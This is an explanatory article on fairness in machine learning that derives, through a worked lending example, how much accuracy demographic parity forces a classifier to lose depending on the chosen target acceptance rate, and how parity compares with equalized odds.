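# The accuracy cost of demographic parity when the target acceptance rate differs from the base rate

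## Base rates, acceptance rates and demographic parity

Demographic parity is a fairness requirement for systems that accept or reject people, such as credit models and hiring tools. It requires a system to accept the same share of every group. The groups are usually ones that discrimination law protects, such as women and men or ethnic groups. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists other names for the requirement, including statistical parity, independence, equal acceptance rate and benchmarking.

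The main practical objection to demographic parity is that it can reduce accuracy. Groups often differ in the outcome a system predicts. If a larger share of one group than of another would repay a loan, a lender that accepts both groups at the same rate will have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would not. The number of mistakes depends partly on the quality of its predictions and partly on the acceptance rate it chooses.

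### A lender and its applicants

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. In group A, 50 percent of applicants (400 people) would repay a loan, compared with 30 percent (60 people) in group B.

The lender wants to know whether each applicant will repay. The *label* records the outcome as positive for somebody who repays and negative for somebody who does not, which always simplifies the facts a little. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, work through credit data that the US Federal Reserve published in 2007, where the label depends on whether a person fell 90 days behind on any account, or acquired a public record item or a new collection-agency account, within a set period. Defaults vary in how much the creditor eventually recovers and how long that takes, but a yes-or-no label records neither. The example of the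 invented lender assumes that the labels are correct and exist for every applicant, whereas real lenders never find out whether the people they turned down would have repaid.

The *base rate* of a group, written p, is the share of its members with a positive label. It is 50 percent for A and 30 percent for B.

A *classifier* is a rule that uses what the lender knows about an applicant to make a prediction. The lender accepts applicants with a positive prediction and rejects those with a negative one. Most classifiers compute a *score*, which is higher the more likely repayment looks, and accept everyone whose score is above a cut-off called the *threshold*. The *acceptance rate*, written r, is the share of a group that the classifier accepts. A lender can reach almost any acceptance rate with the same scores by raising the threshold to accept fewer people or lowering it to accept more.

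Suppose the lender's classifier sorts 100 typical members of group A like this:

| | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 (true positives) | 5 (false positives) | 45 |
| Rejected | 10 (false negatives) | 45 (true negatives) | 55 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The base rate, 50 in 100, is in the bottom row, and the acceptance rate, 45 in 100, is in the right-hand column. A *false positive* is an accepted person whose label is negative, here a borrower who defaults. A *false negative* is a rejected person whose label is positive, here someone who would have repaid. *Accuracy* is the share of decisions that match the label, here 40 plus 45 out of 100, or 85 percent. The total error is the remaining 15 percent.

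Accuracy weights both kinds of mistake equally, though a real lender would not, since a bad loan loses much more than a good loan earns. Barocas and colleagues assume a loss six times the gain in their credit example. Accuracy is still the usual measure in research on this subject, and researchers can use it without first agreeing on how much each kind of mistake should count.

In the table, false positives are 5 percent of group A. The *false positive rate*, by contrast, is the share of non-repayers whom the classifier accepts, which is 5 out of 50, or 10 percent. The *true positive rate* is the share of repayers whom it accepts, which is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. Credit modellers often call default the "positive" outcome because they are trying to detect it. This swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative, and Barocas and colleagues single it out as a frequent source of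 confusion. Here, positive always means the good outcome for the lender.

### What demographic parity requires

Demographic parity holds when the acceptance rates of all groups are equal. In symbols, with two groups, it is the condition r_A = r_B.

The lender does not meet demographic parity if its classifier works equally well on both groups, accepting 80 percent of repayers and 10 percent of non-repayers in each. Of 100 members of group B, 30 would repay, and 24 of them get a loan. The other 70 would not repay, and 7 of them get a loan. The acceptance rate is therefore 31 percent for B, compared with 45 percent for A.

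The same gap appears in the make-up of the borrowers. The lender accepts 360 applicants from A and 62 from B, so B makes up about 15 percent of those accepted, compared with 20 percent of the 1,000 applicants. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that acceptance rates are equal exactly when each group's share of the accepted matches its share of the applicants.

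Demographic parity does not depend on the labels. An acceptance rate depends only on the row totals in the right-hand column of the table, 45 and 55. Changing any applicant's label from "would repay" to "would not" moves that person to the neighbouring cell in the same row, so the row totals do not change, and neither does whether parity holds. The sample code in the online course text *Group Fairness Metrics* passes the true labels to the software that computes group acceptance rates, and a comment beside that line notes that the software ignores them.

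A lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting 40 in 100 applicants from group A after careful scoring and 40 in 100 from group B by drawing lots. Barocas and colleagues describe a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another at the same rate. The carelessly chosen recruits perform worse on average, which gives their group an undeserved bad track record. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a deliberate version, in which an employer picks unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against it later. Even without malice, a lender with plenty of past data on A and very little on B will score applicants from B less accurately, and equal acceptance rates will hide that.

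Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed *equalized odds* as an alternative to demographic parity. It requires every group to have the same true positive and false positive rates. This means comparing repayers with repayers and non-repayers with non-repayers, rather than comparing whole groups regardless of their labels.

The hypothetical lender satisfies equalized odds exactly, accepting 80 percent of repayers and 10 percent of non-repayers in both groups, but still misses demographic parity by 14 percentage points. Bargh and colleagues show that a classifier can satisfy both criteria only if the base rates are equal or if it accepts repayers and non-repayers at the same rate, in which case its decisions carry no information about repayment.

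They illustrate the point with their own example of a mortgage lender, which has 6,000 experienced workers with a base rate of 33 percent and 2,000 young workers with a base rate of 10 percent. One classifier accepts 70 percent of the repayers and 30 percent of the non-repayers in both groups, so it accepts about 43 percent of the experienced workers and 34 percent of the young workers. A second classifier accepts 30 percent of each group, which satisfies demographic parity, and also accepts 70 percent of the repayers in each. But it accepts 10 percent of the experienced non-repayers and about 26 percent of the young ones.

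Real credit scores behave similarly. When Barocas and colleagues set thresholds on the Federal Reserve data so that all four racial groups had the same acceptance rate, the false positive rate for Black borrowers was more than three times the rate for Asian borrowers.

### Why people ask for it

The simplest reason to want demographic parity is access. Some people hold that every group has an equal claim to goods such as loans and jobs, so lenders and employers should distribute them in proportion to each group's size. Dwork and colleagues consider parity an inadequate definition of fairness, but they give an example of a harm it can prevent. An advertiser shows people with high credit scores an attractive loan offer and everyone else a less attractive one. If nearly all members of a minority get the second offer, a hostile advertiser can replace it with something insulting, driving away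 almost the whole minority while keeping most other customers. Under parity, the minority would get each offer in the same proportions as everyone else, so the advertiser could not single them out this way.

A second reason for demographic parity is that the labels may reflect past discrimination, in which case a gap in base rates does little to justify a gap in acceptance rates. Even when the labels are accurate, the gap may have an unjust history. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) distinguish the abilities a person could have developed, the abilities the person did develop, and the abilities that a CV or an interview measures. Schooling and parental income can create differences between the first and the second, and faulty measurement can create differences between the second and the third. They use two counterexamples to reject the rule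 that parity is right whenever injustice or mismeasurement explains the difference between groups, and wrong otherwise, and they conclude that knowing the cause of a gap does not settle whether to enforce equal rates.

US agencies compare selection rates between groups when they look for discrimination in hiring. European Union law recognizes indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that a statistical gap does not prove discrimination but can help to create a presumption of it, which shifts the burden of proof to whoever made the decisions. Equal rates don't rule out discrimination either. In the Netherlands, the Institute for Human Rights has a framework for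 assessing risk profiling which, as Bargh and colleagues report, calls for comparing each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. Analysts used that comparison to study how the government selected students for checks on their grants.

Cases like the Dutch one also show why demographic parity is convenient. An auditor needs only the decisions and each person's group to compute acceptance rates, and can usually get both. Computing a true positive rate also requires knowing the correct decision for every person, including the students whom no one investigated.

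None of these reasons carries over automatically from one kind of decision to another. Grazioso and colleagues point out that a doctor has no reason to diagnose an illness equally often in women and men if it is more common in one sex. They regard the choice between criteria as normative, and say it depends on what a society values and on the decision at hand.

### The number that parity leaves open

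Demographic parity requires the lender to accept both groups at the same rate, r_A = r_B, but does not specify the rate itself. The lender could accept 10 percent of each group, 45 percent of each, everybody, or nobody. Someone therefore has to choose the common rate, called the *target rate*, t.

The target acceptance rate has to come from outside the training data. Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto (2018) make this point in *Tuning Fairness by Marginalizing Latent Target Labels*, where the user sets the target rate for training the classifier. They note that anyone can estimate a base rate by counting labels, but a target rate describes how things ought to look. They suggest three natural candidates: the higher of the two base rates, the lower one, and the average. For the lender, these are 50, 30 and 40 percent. One could as easily argue for 46 percent, the share of all 1,000 applicants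 who would repay, or for the rate that matches the number of loans the bank can fund.

According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, the many existing methods for enforcing parity gave users no direct way to set the acceptance rate. Users could set things such as the permitted amount of violation, but the training procedure determined the acceptance rate. A lender using one of these methods would still have a target rate, but one that nobody had chosen or perhaps even looked at.

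The choice matters for accuracy because, as Hardt and colleagues argue, demographic parity rules out even a perfect classifier when base rates differ. A lender that could foresee every repayment would accept 50 in 100 applicants from group A and 30 in 100 from group B, and no single value of t equals both.

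## One group with a fixed acceptance rate

A fixed acceptance rate can reduce accuracy even when there is only one group. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants, of whom 40 would repay, and must accept exactly 60. Even if it knew who would repay, it would have to lend to at least 20 people who would default. If it must accept exactly 25, it can choose 25 repayers, but it has to turn away the other 15. Perfect accuracy is possible only if the required number is 40.

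In both cases, the number of unavoidable mistakes is the difference between the number of loans and the number of repayers. We can show by counting that this is true of every group and every classifier.

### Counting the errors

The people a classifier accepts are its true positives and its false positives. The people with positive labels are its true positives and its false negatives, because the classifier either accepts or rejects each of them. With every count written as a share of the whole group:

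r = true positives + false positives

p = true positives + false negatives

Subtracting one line from the other removes the true positives, which appear in both:

r − p = false positives − false negatives

The classifier that accepted 45 in 100 applicants from group A, where the base rate was 50 percent, made 5 false positives and 10 false negatives. Both sides of the equation equal −5, since 5 − 10 = 45 − 50.

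The total error is false positives plus false negatives. Neither can be less than zero, so their sum is at least as large as the difference between them, whichever way round one takes the difference:

error ≥ |r − p|

The right-hand side is the *error floor*, the least total error possible at that acceptance rate. It is 20 percent for the lender that must accept 60 applicants and 15 percent for the lender that must accept 25.

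The same count also gives the exact error. The sum of any two numbers is the difference between them plus twice the smaller one (10 and 5 add up to 15, which is 5 plus twice 5). Therefore:

error = |r − p| + 2 × min(false positives, false negatives)

When a group's acceptance rate r is fixed and its base rate is p, an error rate of at least |r − p| is unavoidable. Any further errors come from choosing the wrong people to accept. For group A, 5 of the 15 errors are unavoidable and the other 10 come from this choice.

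The factor of two arises because errors can be removed in pairs. If the lender has accepted somebody who will default and rejected somebody who would repay, swapping those two decisions removes two errors without changing the number of loans. The lender can repeat this until it runs out of one kind of error. The remaining error rate is |r − p|, and the errors are either all false positives or all false negatives.

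Such exchanges would remove errors without changing the acceptance rate, but a lender can't know to make them if its information doesn't distinguish the two applicants. Better data or a better model might reduce these errors, but neither can reduce the forced ones while the acceptance rate stays the same.

Geographers use a similar split when they compare maps. Pontius (2000) separates quantification error, where a map has the wrong number of cells in a category, from location error, where the category is in the wrong places. If a map shows 60 cells of woodland in a landscape that has 40, at least 20 cells are wrong wherever the woodland is placed. A 2011 paper, *A Call to Interpret Disagreement Components during Classification Assessment*, recommended reporting such components separately. In a review of 200 articles that cited it, about half had followed this advice.

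### What the rate does to precision and recall

A lender that accepts more people than would repay (r > p) must make some false positives, which limits its precision. One that accepts fewer (r < p) must make some false negatives, which limits its recall.

*Precision* is the share of accepted people whose label is positive. If a lender accepts 60 of 100 applicants and only 40 of the 100 would repay, precision is at most 40/60, or 67 percent, though the lender can still accept every repayer. In general, precision cannot exceed p/r when the acceptance rate r is larger than the base rate p. *Recall* is another name for the true positive rate. If the lender accepts only 25 applicants, recall is at most 25/40, or 62.5 percent, though the lender can still avoid every default. In general, recall cannot exceed r/p when r is smaller than p.

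The table below shows the possible results for 100 applicants, 40 of whom would repay. The column for lots gives the average result of choosing applicants at random, and the worst case is a lender that makes as many wrong decisions as possible.

| Accepted | Fewest possible errors | Errors when drawing lots | Most possible errors | Highest precision | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | no loans | 0% |
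| 25 | 15 | 45 | 65 | 100% | 62.5% |
| 40 | 0 | 48 | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 20 | 52 | 100 | 67% | 100% |
| 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40% | 100% |

The floor gives defaults and missed good loans the same weight. If a default loses six times what a good loan earns, as in the textbook credit example of Barocas and colleagues, then the 20 forced defaults of the lender that accepts 60 cost as much as 120 missed good loans. The lender that accepts 25 misses only 15 good loans, so it loses far less money even though the two floors are close in accuracy.

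### The published versions of the result

Kehrenberg and colleagues stated the idea informally in *Tuning Fairness by Marginalizing Latent Target Labels*, when they explained why accuracy changed as they varied the target rate in an experiment. They wrote that acceptance rates that differ from the base rate "necessarily lead to" misclassifications. They reasoned that if the predictions and labels contain different shares of positives, at least one prediction must differ from its label, but this doesn't establish how many do.

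*Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels* (Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto, 2020), a later version of the work, proves in Theorem 2 that accuracy is at most 1 − |r − p|, where p is the "base acceptance rate" and r is the "predictive acceptance rate". Since accuracy is one minus the total error, the total error is at least |r − p|. Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto had already proved a different theorem about how often their method's adjusted labels disagree with the original ones, but it limits accuracy only loosely unless few people are close to the classifier's decision boundary. Theorem 2 does not need this condition.

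The appendix to the preprint of *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels* proves the bound by constructing the best possible set of predictions, rather than by subtracting one count from another. The proof fixes the number of people to accept and gives as many of those places as possible to people with positive labels. Any places left over go to people with negative labels. If there are too few places, some people with positive labels are rejected. Counting the correct decisions in each case gives the bound.

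The printed proof swaps the formulas for the two cases where the acceptance rate and base rate differ. If 40 of 100 applicants would repay and 25 get loans, the printed formula gives 115 correct decisions out of 100. The correct formula gives 85, and the theorem still holds.

Constructing the best case proves that some assignment of decisions always reaches the floor, which the inequality does not show. So nobody can prove a higher floor from r and p alone. The exact formula also gives how far any particular classifier is from that best case.

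Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove the same bound in a different way in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, as a lemma for a result about two groups. They use total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no outcome, the distance between the distributions of labels and predictions is |r − p|, and they show that the error is at least this large.

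Their proof takes one line. If a positive label or an acceptance counts as 1 and a negative label or a rejection counts as 0, the average label is the base rate p and the average decision is the acceptance rate r. For each person, the label minus the decision is 0 if they agree, 1 for a false negative and −1 for a false positive. The average of these differences is p − r, and the average of their absolute values is the total error. False negatives and false positives can cancel in the first average but not in the second, so the total error is at least |p − r|.

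The avoidable errors are the false positives and false negatives that cancel each other in r − p. Each such pair leaves r − p unchanged but adds two errors, which gives the term 2 × min(false positives, false negatives).

### Which classifiers the floor applies to

The count doesn't depend on how the classifier works, whether it is a logistic regression, a neural network, a loan officer or a lottery. Zhao and Gordon point out that their bounds hold for all algorithms, including ones that first transform the data to hide group membership. The lemma also covers rules that use chance. If a lender gives an applicant a loan with probability 0.7, the coded decision is 0.7, and its distance from the label is the probability of a mistake.

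The argument requires the acceptance rate, base rate and error rate to describe the same people and the same labels. Suppose 40 percent of last year's applicants would have repaid, so the lender accepts 40 percent of this year's. If 50 percent of this year's applicants would repay, the error rate must be at least 10 percent, even though the lender matched the only base rate it knew. Errors are also measured against the recorded labels, so when a label is wrong, a "forced error" may be a correct decision.

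The floor depends only on the two rates, so an outsider can calculate it. Sabato and Yom-Tov (2026), in *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics*, consider a health insurer that uses an unpublished method to flag people as at risk of diabetes. The public knows only how many people the insurer flags in each US state, and government agencies publish how common diabetes is there. The smallest error consistent with those figures is the gap between the two rates in each state, averaged across states and weighted by population. A large average gap proves, without access to individual decisions, that the method makes many mistakes.

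We can infer much less from a small gap, because a real classifier's error can be far above the floor. Sabato and Yom-Tov illustrate this with two invented regions of equal size. In the left region, 30 percent of people have positive labels and the classifier accepts 50 percent. In the right region, both figures are 70 percent. The floors are 20 percent and zero, so the classifier's overall error could be as low as 10 percent. That would require it to make no mistakes in the right region and only false positives in the left.

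Now suppose that the classifier satisfies equalized odds, meaning that its false positive rate and true positive rate are the same in both regions. The published figures then imply that it accepts 35 percent of people with negative labels and rejects 15 percent of people with positive labels, for an overall error of 25 percent. In the left region it makes 24.5 false positives and 4.5 false negatives per 100 people, or 29 errors, of which the acceptance rate makes 20 unavoidable. In the right region it makes 10.5 of each, or 21 errors, none of which the acceptance rate makes unavoidable.

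### Reaching the floor

A classifier reaches the floor only when its errors are all false positives or all false negatives. Accepting everybody does this without any skill. Nobody is rejected, so there are no false negatives, and the 60 errors in the bottom row of the table are exactly the forced ones. Rejecting everybody also reaches the floor, because it produces no false positives. Reaching the floor is therefore not evidence that a classifier's predictions are good.

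Between the two extremes the lender needs some information to reach the floor, but it has to sort every applicant correctly only at 40 loans. To reach the floor of 15 errors with 25 loans, it has to find 25 applicants who are certain to repay, and it needs to know nothing about the other 75. With 60 loans it has to find 40 applicants who are certain to default, and it doesn't need to tell the other 60 apart.

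When r equals p, the floor is zero, which means only that the right choice of people would give perfect accuracy. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat the case this way in their proof. Suppose the lender accepts 40 applicants, of whom 25 repay. It makes 15 false positives, and because it rejects 15 applicants who would have repaid, it also makes 15 false negatives. Since the floor is zero, all 30 errors are due to the choice of people. A lender that chose the 40 at random would average 48 errors, more than the 40 it would make by refusing everybody.

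An acceptance rate equal to the base rate is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. It implies only that false positives and false negatives are equally common, and both could be rare or frequent.

### The floor is not the price of the constraint

When somebody imposes an acceptance rate of r, most lenders lose either more or less accuracy than |r − p|.

Suppose the lender that accepts 40 applicants and makes 30 errors must now accept 60, and that 9 of the next 20 applicants on its list would repay. It then makes 32 errors, of which 26 are false positives and 6 are false negatives. The floor on errors has risen from 0 to 20, but the lender makes only 2 more errors than before. This is because it was already lending to 15 people who would default, and those loans now count towards the 20 errors that are unavoidable at this rate. In the arithmetical sense, all 30 of the original errors were avoidable,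 but only 12 of the 32 errors at the new rate are.

The loss can also exceed the floor. Suppose a more cautious lender accepts 25 applicants, all of whom repay. Its 15 errors are all missed repayers, and 15 is the floor for its acceptance rate. If it must then accept 40 applicants to match the base rate, only 5 of the next 15 on its list would repay. It would have 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, so its errors would rise from 15 to 20 even though the floor would fall from 15 to zero.

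The *extra error* from a constraint is the number of errors at the imposed rate minus the number the same scores would produce without the constraint. It depends on how many of the people whose decisions change are repayers, which can't be determined from r and p alone. The exception is a lender with perfect information. Without the constraint, it would accept exactly the 40 repayers and make no errors, so all 20 of its errors at 60 loans are extra error.

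## Two groups that must share one acceptance rate

A perfect classifier accepts each group at its base rate, so demographic parity rules it out when two groups' base rates differ. Hardt and colleagues considered this a serious flaw in parity. They wrote that a perfect classifier "can hardly be considered discriminatory" because it only reproduces actual outcomes. They concluded that the loss from imposing parity could be substantial, but gave no formula for it.

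They credited the criticism to Dwork and colleagues, whose own example of lost usefulness is different. Suppose the most talented students in a minority go into science and engineering, while the most talented in the majority go into finance. An organization that doesn't know this recruits economists from both groups at equal rates and ends up with the minority's weaker students. The organization could avoid these mistakes without changing its rates by taking group membership into account, whereas parity forces even a lender with perfect information to make mistakes.

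### The two error rates add up to at least the gap

Zhao and Gordon worked out how many mistakes in their 2019 paper. They proved that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, then:

error in A + error in B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

Each error is a share of its own group. For the lender, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percent.

The proof follows from the one-group floor. If both groups have the acceptance rate t, then:

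error in A ≥ |t − p_A|

error in B ≥ |t − p_B|

Each group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and the shared acceptance rate t. The distances from p_A to t and from t to p_B add up to at least the distance from p_A to p_B. The two error rates therefore add up to at least the gap between the base rates.

At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the gap or more, because two numbers that add up to 20 cannot both be below 10. However good its data are, the lender will misjudge at least a tenth of the applicants in A or at least a tenth of those in B.

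How much this matters depends on the size of the gap. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) reports base-rate gaps for three public datasets: about 20 percentage points between men and women in US data on who earns more than $50,000, 13 points between Black and white defendants in data on who reoffends within two years, and 9 points between white and non-white people in Californian income data. Under parity, at least one group in each pair would have an error rate of at least 10, 6.6 and 4.3 percent respectively. Models for these tasks make many mistakes even without parity, so these minimums do not show how much accuracy the models would lose under parity.

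Zhao and Gordon show that the theorem cannot be strengthened without further assumptions. In their example, everyone in one group has a positive label and nobody in the other does, so the base rates differ by 100 points. A classifier that accepts everybody satisfies parity, makes no errors in the first group and is wrong about every member of the second. The two groups' error rates therefore sum to exactly 100 percent, which is the theorem's lower bound. When the base rates are equal, the bound is zero and parity forces no errors.

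Zhao and Gordon studied *fair representations*, which are versions of the data transformed so that nobody can work out a person's group from them. Any classifier that uses only such data satisfies parity automatically. The theorem limits how far a transformation can do what some researchers had hoped, which was to remove the group information and keep everything useful for prediction. The limit arises because group membership itself helps predict the label when base rates differ.

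Training methods usually achieve parity only approximately. If the acceptance rates differ by d, the same argument on the ruler gives a minimum sum of |p_A − p_B| − d, because the errors no longer have to cover the distance between the two acceptance rates. A small departure from parity therefore lowers the minimum only slightly, and the minimum reaches zero once the acceptance rates differ by as much as the base rates do. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, restate the theorem with a term like d that measures how different the two groups still look after the transformation. The acceptance rates of the lender's original classifier are 14 points apart, so its two error rates must add up to at least 6 percent. They add up to 28 percent, 15 in A and 13 in B.

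### The common rate that costs the least accuracy

The theorem does not identify a single best target rate. For any t between 30 and 50 percent, A's floor is 50 − t and B's is t − 30. These always add up to 20 points, so raising the target only shifts the minimum error from A to B. The sum grows by two points for every point t moves outside that range.

Overall accuracy depends on the total number of mistakes, and a 10 percent error rate means 80 mistakes in group A but 20 in group B. Zhao and Gordon point out that their sum of the two groups' error rates gives both groups the same weight whatever their size, and that the overall error can be small even if the error for a minority is large.

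The appropriate weighting appears as Corollary 2.1 in *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels*, which applies the one-group bound to each group and averages by size. For the lender, whose applicants are 80 percent A and 20 percent B, the smallest possible overall error is:

0.8 × |t − 50| + 0.2 × |t − 30|

Suppose a lender with perfect information raises its target from 40 to 41 percent. It can now accept 8 more repayers from A, which removes 8 errors. It must also accept 2 more people from B, where no repayers are left, which adds 2 errors. Each one-point increase therefore reduces total errors by 6 until the target reaches 50 percent. Above 50 percent, A has no repayers left either, and each one-point increase adds 10 errors.

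The best common rate for a perfect predictor is therefore the base rate of the larger group. At that rate, accuracy falls by the smaller group's share of the applicants times the gap in base rates, here 0.2 × 20, or 4 percentage points.

Kehrenberg and colleagues state the result for the common case in which the smaller group also has the lower base rate. If B had 800 applicants and A had 200, the best rate would be 30 percent, and the accuracy loss would again be 4 points. If the groups were equal in size, every target between the two base rates would lower accuracy by 10 points, the largest loss a 20-point gap can cause at the best target.

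The table gives the results for a lender with perfect information and 1,000 applicants. With perfect information, the last column also equals the extra error.

| Target rate | What the lender does in A (800 people) | What the lender does in B (200 people) | Error in A | Error in B | Accuracy lost overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | refuses 160 repayers | makes no mistakes | 20% | 0% | 16 points |
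| 40% | refuses 80 repayers | accepts 20 defaulters | 10% | 10% | 10 points |
| 46% | refuses 32 repayers | accepts 32 defaulters | 4% | 16% | 6.4 points |
| 50% | makes no mistakes | accepts 40 defaulters | 0% | 20% | 4 points |
| 60% | accepts 80 defaulters | accepts 60 defaulters | 10% | 30% | 14 points |

All five rows satisfy demographic parity, but the largest accuracy loss is four times the smallest. A figure for the accuracy lost to demographic parity is therefore incomplete without the target acceptance rate.

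In the 46 percent row, the acceptance rate equals the base rate of all the applicants together, so the lender makes 460 loans and there are 460 repayers. If we treated the applicants as one population, the error floor would be zero. But the lender has to refuse 32 repayers from A and make 32 loans to people in B who will default. In the exact formula for a single group, applied to the pool, |r − p| is zero, and all 64 errors come from the term for mistakes that cancel. Someone who knew only the pooled rates could not detect these errors.

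At targets of 30, 50 and 60 percent, by contrast, all the mistakes are of one kind, and the pooled floor is correct. So for a perfect predictor, applying the target to each group separately adds errors only when the target is strictly between the two base rates.

### Who the errors fall on

At the target acceptance rate that minimizes mistakes, the lender makes 40 mistakes, all in group B. They affect one in five of that group's applicants, while all 800 applicants from group A are judged correctly. Each mistake is a loan that ends in default, so 40 of the 100 loans to group B default, compared with none of the 400 loans to group A.

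Kehrenberg and colleagues object that this accepts lower accuracy in the smaller group and makes up for it with very good accuracy in the larger one. They consider it "fairer" to aim for equal accuracy in both groups, which leads to the simple average of the two base rates. For the lender, that average is 40 percent, and the floor there is 10 percent in each group.

Another reason for their choice of the average, 40 percent, is that it minimizes the higher of the two groups' error rates. At least one group's error rate must be at least half the gap, so a lender cannot get the higher rate below 10 percent. A target of 50 percent instead minimizes the total number of mistakes.

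Moving the target from 50 to 40 percent removes 20 errors in B and adds 80 in A, because A has four times as many applicants. The smaller the minority, the more errors in the majority it takes to remove one in the minority. If B had only 20 of the 1,000 applicants, the most accurate target would lower overall accuracy by 0.4 points, which few people would notice, but the lender would still be wrong about one in five applicants from B. Cutting that to one in ten would raise the overall loss to 10 points.

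Equal error rates are also a limited form of equality here. At 40 percent, the errors in A are all refusals of people who would have repaid, and the errors in B are all loans to people who will default. A refused repayer has a clear complaint, but a loan that ends in default may or may not have helped the borrower, and the choice between accepting more people and accepting fewer will depend on whether it did. Moreover, setting the target at the average of the two base rates equalizes only the lowest error rate possible for each group. A lender with poor data on group B could set the target at 40 percent and still be far less accurate for B than for A.

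Kehrenberg and colleagues also had a practical reason to prefer the average. They discarded part of their test data so that both groups had the same base rate, reasoning that if unequal base rates are a defect in the training data, they are also a defect in the test data. Balancing the groups in this way prevents high accuracy in the larger group from outweighing low accuracy in the smaller one.

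### More than two groups

The rule about the larger group does not carry over directly to three or more groups. In the 2022 journal version of their paper, Zhao and Gordon extend their bound on the sum of the group errors to more than two groups. They report that the extended bound has no explicit formula but can be computed efficiently with a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem.

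Suppose a lender has perfect information and yes-or-no labels, and we order all applicants by their group's base rate. The most accurate shared acceptance rate is the base rate of the middle applicant's group. Raising the acceptance rate by a point reduces errors in groups with higher base rates and increases them in the others, so total error is lowest when half the applicants are on each side.

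Suppose 400 applicants come from a group with a base rate of 50 percent, 350 from one with 40 percent and 250 from one with 20 percent. If applicants are ordered by their group's base rate, the middle one belongs to the 40 percent group. A 40 percent target forces 40 errors in the first group and 50 in the last, or 9 percent overall. A target of 50 percent, the base rate of the largest group, would force 110 errors. With two groups, the middle applicant always belongs to the larger one, so the simpler rule of using the largest group's base rate works.

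### Equalized odds does not exclude the perfect predictor

A lender with perfect information accepts all the repayers and none of the defaulters in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates are. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a main advantage of their criterion. The criterion also gives a lender a reason to improve its predictions, since better predictions make it easier to satisfy.

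When equalized odds holds, there is a simple relation between acceptance rates and base rates. A group's acceptance rate is its share of repayers times the true positive rate, plus its share of non-repayers times the false positive rate. Both of these rates are the same in A and B, so subtracting one group's acceptance rate from the other's gives:

r_A − r_B = (p_A − p_B) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

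For the lender's original classifier, the two rates are 80 and 10 percent. They differ by 70 points, so the 20-point gap in base rates produces a gap in acceptance rates of 0.70 × 20 = 14 points.

Zhao and colleagues prove that under equalized odds, the gap in acceptance rates is never larger than the gap in base rates. They use this to argue for transforming the data so that repayers look alike across the two groups, and so do non-repayers, instead of making the groups look alike as wholes. They write that the lower bound on the sum of errors then vanishes, though strictly it reaches zero only when the classifier is perfect. For the lender's original classifier, it is 6 percent. Still, a base-rate gap of any size rules out perfect accuracy under parity but not under equalized odds.

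### Parity and equalized odds together

Some people would like both criteria at once. If r_A − r_B is zero and the base rates differ, the equation above requires the true positive rate to equal the false positive rate, which is the conflict that Bargh and colleagues described. Matsui Smola and Smola add a bound on the error as the acceptance rates move towards each other. For a classifier that satisfies equalized odds, with p as the base rate of all the applicants together:

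error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − |r_A − r_B| / |p_A − p_B|)

The derivation starts with the overall error, which is p times the share of repayers whom the classifier rejects, plus (1 − p) times the share of non-repayers whom it accepts. Replacing both p and 1 − p with the smaller of the two cannot raise this total. The result is the smaller of p and 1 − p, multiplied by 1 − (true positive rate − false positive rate). The expression in brackets equals the ratio of the two gaps because of the equation for the acceptance rates.

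The lender's overall base rate is 46 percent. With its acceptance gap of 14 points, the lower bound on its error is 46 × 0.3, or 13.8 percent, close to its actual error of 14.6 percent. Narrowing the gap to 10 points while keeping equalized odds would raise the minimum error to 23 percent. At 5 points the minimum is 34.5 percent, and at zero it is 46 percent, the same error as refusing every applicant.

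Perfect information does not lower the bound. To get the acceptance gap down to 10 points, a lender that foresees every repayment could refuse all of the defaulters and a random half of the repayers in each group. It would then accept 25 percent of A and 15 percent of B. It would make 230 mistakes, exactly the 23 percent in the bound, all of them refusals of people it knows would repay. Exact parity alone lowers this lender's accuracy by 4 points and equalized odds alone does not lower it, but the two together lower it by 46 points.

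A lender can also satisfy equalized odds without being required to. Suppose it can predict perfectly who will repay but may base its decisions only on that prediction. It must then treat all repayers alike and all defaulters alike, regardless of group, which satisfies equalized odds. If a regulator then imposes parity, the lender can do no better than refuse everybody. To reach the 4 percent floor in the table, it must accept 40 defaulters from B and none from A, so it needs to know each applicant's group, or at least have information closely related to it.

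Dwork and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. In their example, an advertiser has two loan offers, and nearly all members of the minority have low credit scores while most of the majority have high ones. Parity requires the minority to see the better offer about as often as everyone else. Members of the majority with low scores are similar to the minority, so they must see it equally often too. Everyone then has the same chance of seeing the better offer, whatever their credit score. Dwork and colleagues propose keeping parity and requiring similar treatment only within each group, which they describe as the essence of preferential treatment.

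*Equal opportunity*, also from Hardt and colleagues, is weaker than equalized odds and easier to combine with parity. It requires only equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. At a target of 50 percent, the lender with perfect information accepts every repayer in both groups, so adding equal opportunity to parity doesn't reduce its accuracy any further. The groups' error rates differ only in the false positive rate, which is zero in A and 29 percent in B, where 40 of the 140 defaulters get loans.

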